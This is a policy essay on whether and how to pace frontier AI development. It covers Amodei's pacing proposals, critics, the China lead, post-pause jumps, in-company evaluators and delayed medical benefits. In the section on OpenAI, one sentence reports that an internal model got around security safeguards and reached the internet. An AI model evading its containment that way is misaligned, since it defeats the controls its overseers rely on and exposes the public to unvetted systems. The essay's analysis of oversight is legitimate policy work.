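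President Trump preferred companies' promises to rules. In May he put off even a voluntary review scheme, citing America's lead over China. On September 29 he and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. Trump may therefore be more open to compulsory audits than to a compulsory slowdown.

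Some AI safety advocates also criticise Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example makes everyone else race faster.

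### Whether leaders gain by slowing the race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says more bluntly that the word "frontier" serves to keep competitors out.

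Whether a limit protects the leading company depends on the type of limit. A speed limit does protect it. If every company must wait 90 days between generations, a company that is three months ahead stays about three months ahead. A ceiling on capability lets the others catch up, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop. Amodei's fifth principle would also bind the leader first. Audits and evaluators add fixed costs that a small company would find harder to pay, but exempting companies far from the frontier removes most of that burden.

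On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own ceiling. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as evolving limits on the intelligence of superintelligent systems, with shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, each company proposed the kind of limit that suited its position. But this may be a coincidence, and Amodei's unilateral delay gave competitors time they could use.

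Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind it. The rise fits the suspicion that caution is good for business, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend.

### Support in principle and binding limits

Among the leaders who welcomed the September essay, Amodei has gone furthest in asking for a law that could stop his own company. He wants officials to be able to block internal training as well as releases. He also opposes using federal law to bar stricter state laws, and says that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Anthropic promised substantial financial support for its June testing proposal, so its lobbying in the next Congress will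 show whether it accepts a strict bill that differs from its own.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In an earlier set of recommendations, it wrote that safety research could inform decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development". In August 2026 it asked California for stronger rules, but not for a state power to shut models down. Lotz reports that in September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. The November proposal asks AI laboratories to agree on limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). An agreement among competitors is weaker than a statute because any of them can leave, and it may need the government's help to be lawful.

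Brockman's record shows that supporting limits on AI in principle can be very different from supporting a particular law. He helped launch Leading the Future, the fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, whose New York act ended up requiring only reports and registration. Fifteen months after the launch, he signed an essay asking for limits on superintelligence. The events of summer 2026 may have changed his mind, as they changed Amodei's, but nobody can tell until he or the fund supports a specific bill.

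There is even less evidence about the others. Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded a competing developer the same year. Hassabis supported pacing in September, and Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second pacing essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Both men could reasonably say that they would slow down if everyone had to. Their support is therefore an argument for a binding rule, but legislators can't tell from it how strict a rule the two men would accept.

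### Competitors abroad

The most common objection to any national limit is that developers elsewhere would overtake those who obey it. Amodei makes this argument against a full pause. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. The five 90-day waits in the earlier calculation total 450 days, which is longer than the entire lead.

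This still leaves room for some limits. A country can slow down without falling behind for about as long as its lead lasts, and for longer if it also slows its competitors or reaches an agreement with them. Amodei wants to slow competitors through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Slowing the leader also slows followers who copy its methods, steal its weights or train on its models' answers, though nobody knows by how much.

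A US-China agreement to limit AI development looks distant. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down such calls despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. But Amodei notes that the White House had taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The two governments could apparently accept an information-gathering measure when they could not discuss a limit. The hotline would also be useful later, since neither side will agree to a limit without some way of learning what the other is doing.

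### A jump when the pause ends

Karnofsky worried that developers would advance quickly after a pause because they would have kept collecting chips and improving their algorithms during it. If their computing power grew fourfold a year, the recent rate for training runs, the first runs after a six-month pause could be twice the size of the last ones before it. After a two-year pause they could be 16 times the size, and better algorithms would make the effective jump larger. Society would then face within a few weeks changes it would otherwise have had two years to get used to.

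A government could avoid much of this by limiting the restart as well. For example, it could allow the largest training run to grow only fourfold a year from its size before the pause, however many chips companies had stored. The Asilomar scientists ended their pause similarly, allowing low-risk experiments first and keeping stricter conditions on the rest.

Waiting periods are less of a problem because little accumulates in 14 or even 90 days. The danger is greater with Amodei's fifth principle, since a company that failed its safety test for a year would keep buying chips until it passed. Whether the resulting jump in model size would do harm depends on what safety researchers had learned in the meantime. If their methods worked only on models of the old size, the pause would have made the next model riskier.

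### Checking compliance

Inspectors can use a register of chips to look for forbidden training runs, but it would not help them much to enforce a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Such a limit restricts what a model is used for, and researchers run the same chips whether they use a model to improve its successor or for anything else.

Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, as bank regulators sometimes do with supervisors. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the logs and see whether the research teams had used a new model during its waiting period. It is harder to define what the rule covers. Anthropic lets its safety and security staff use the new model during the 14-day wait. If the model finds an error in the training software, fixing it may make the next model both safer and more capable, and the company decides which purpose to record.

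Anthropic also decides when a model "advances the frontier" and therefore has to wait. A law would need to give both decisions to somebody else and guarantee that evaluators did not depend on the company's goodwill. Such a law could work reasonably well inside the United States. Placing evaluators inside companies makes domestic pacing easiest to check, but it is among the hardest methods to extend abroad, because American officials could not place them inside a Chinese company without China's consent.

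### The benefits that a delay postpones

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he gives this as a reason for urgency. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a year's delay, and they would not benefit from the greater safety that followed.

As a rough calculation, suppose that postponing AI's benefits by a year makes them worth 3 per cent less, and that a catastrophe would destroy them all. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that probability to about 7 per cent or lower. Ten per cent is within the range that insiders consider plausible, since Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above that. Someone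 who cared mainly about people who are ill today would put the loss from delay above 3 per cent and so require a larger reduction in risk.

Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a slowdown, so it would not postpone every benefit. The argument is weaker in assuming that a year would reduce the risk at all. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce it if companies spent the time on alignment, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are good subjects for research. A company can do this for a few weeks by moving 100 employees to other work. Nobody has yet proposed how a government would make every company do the same for a year.
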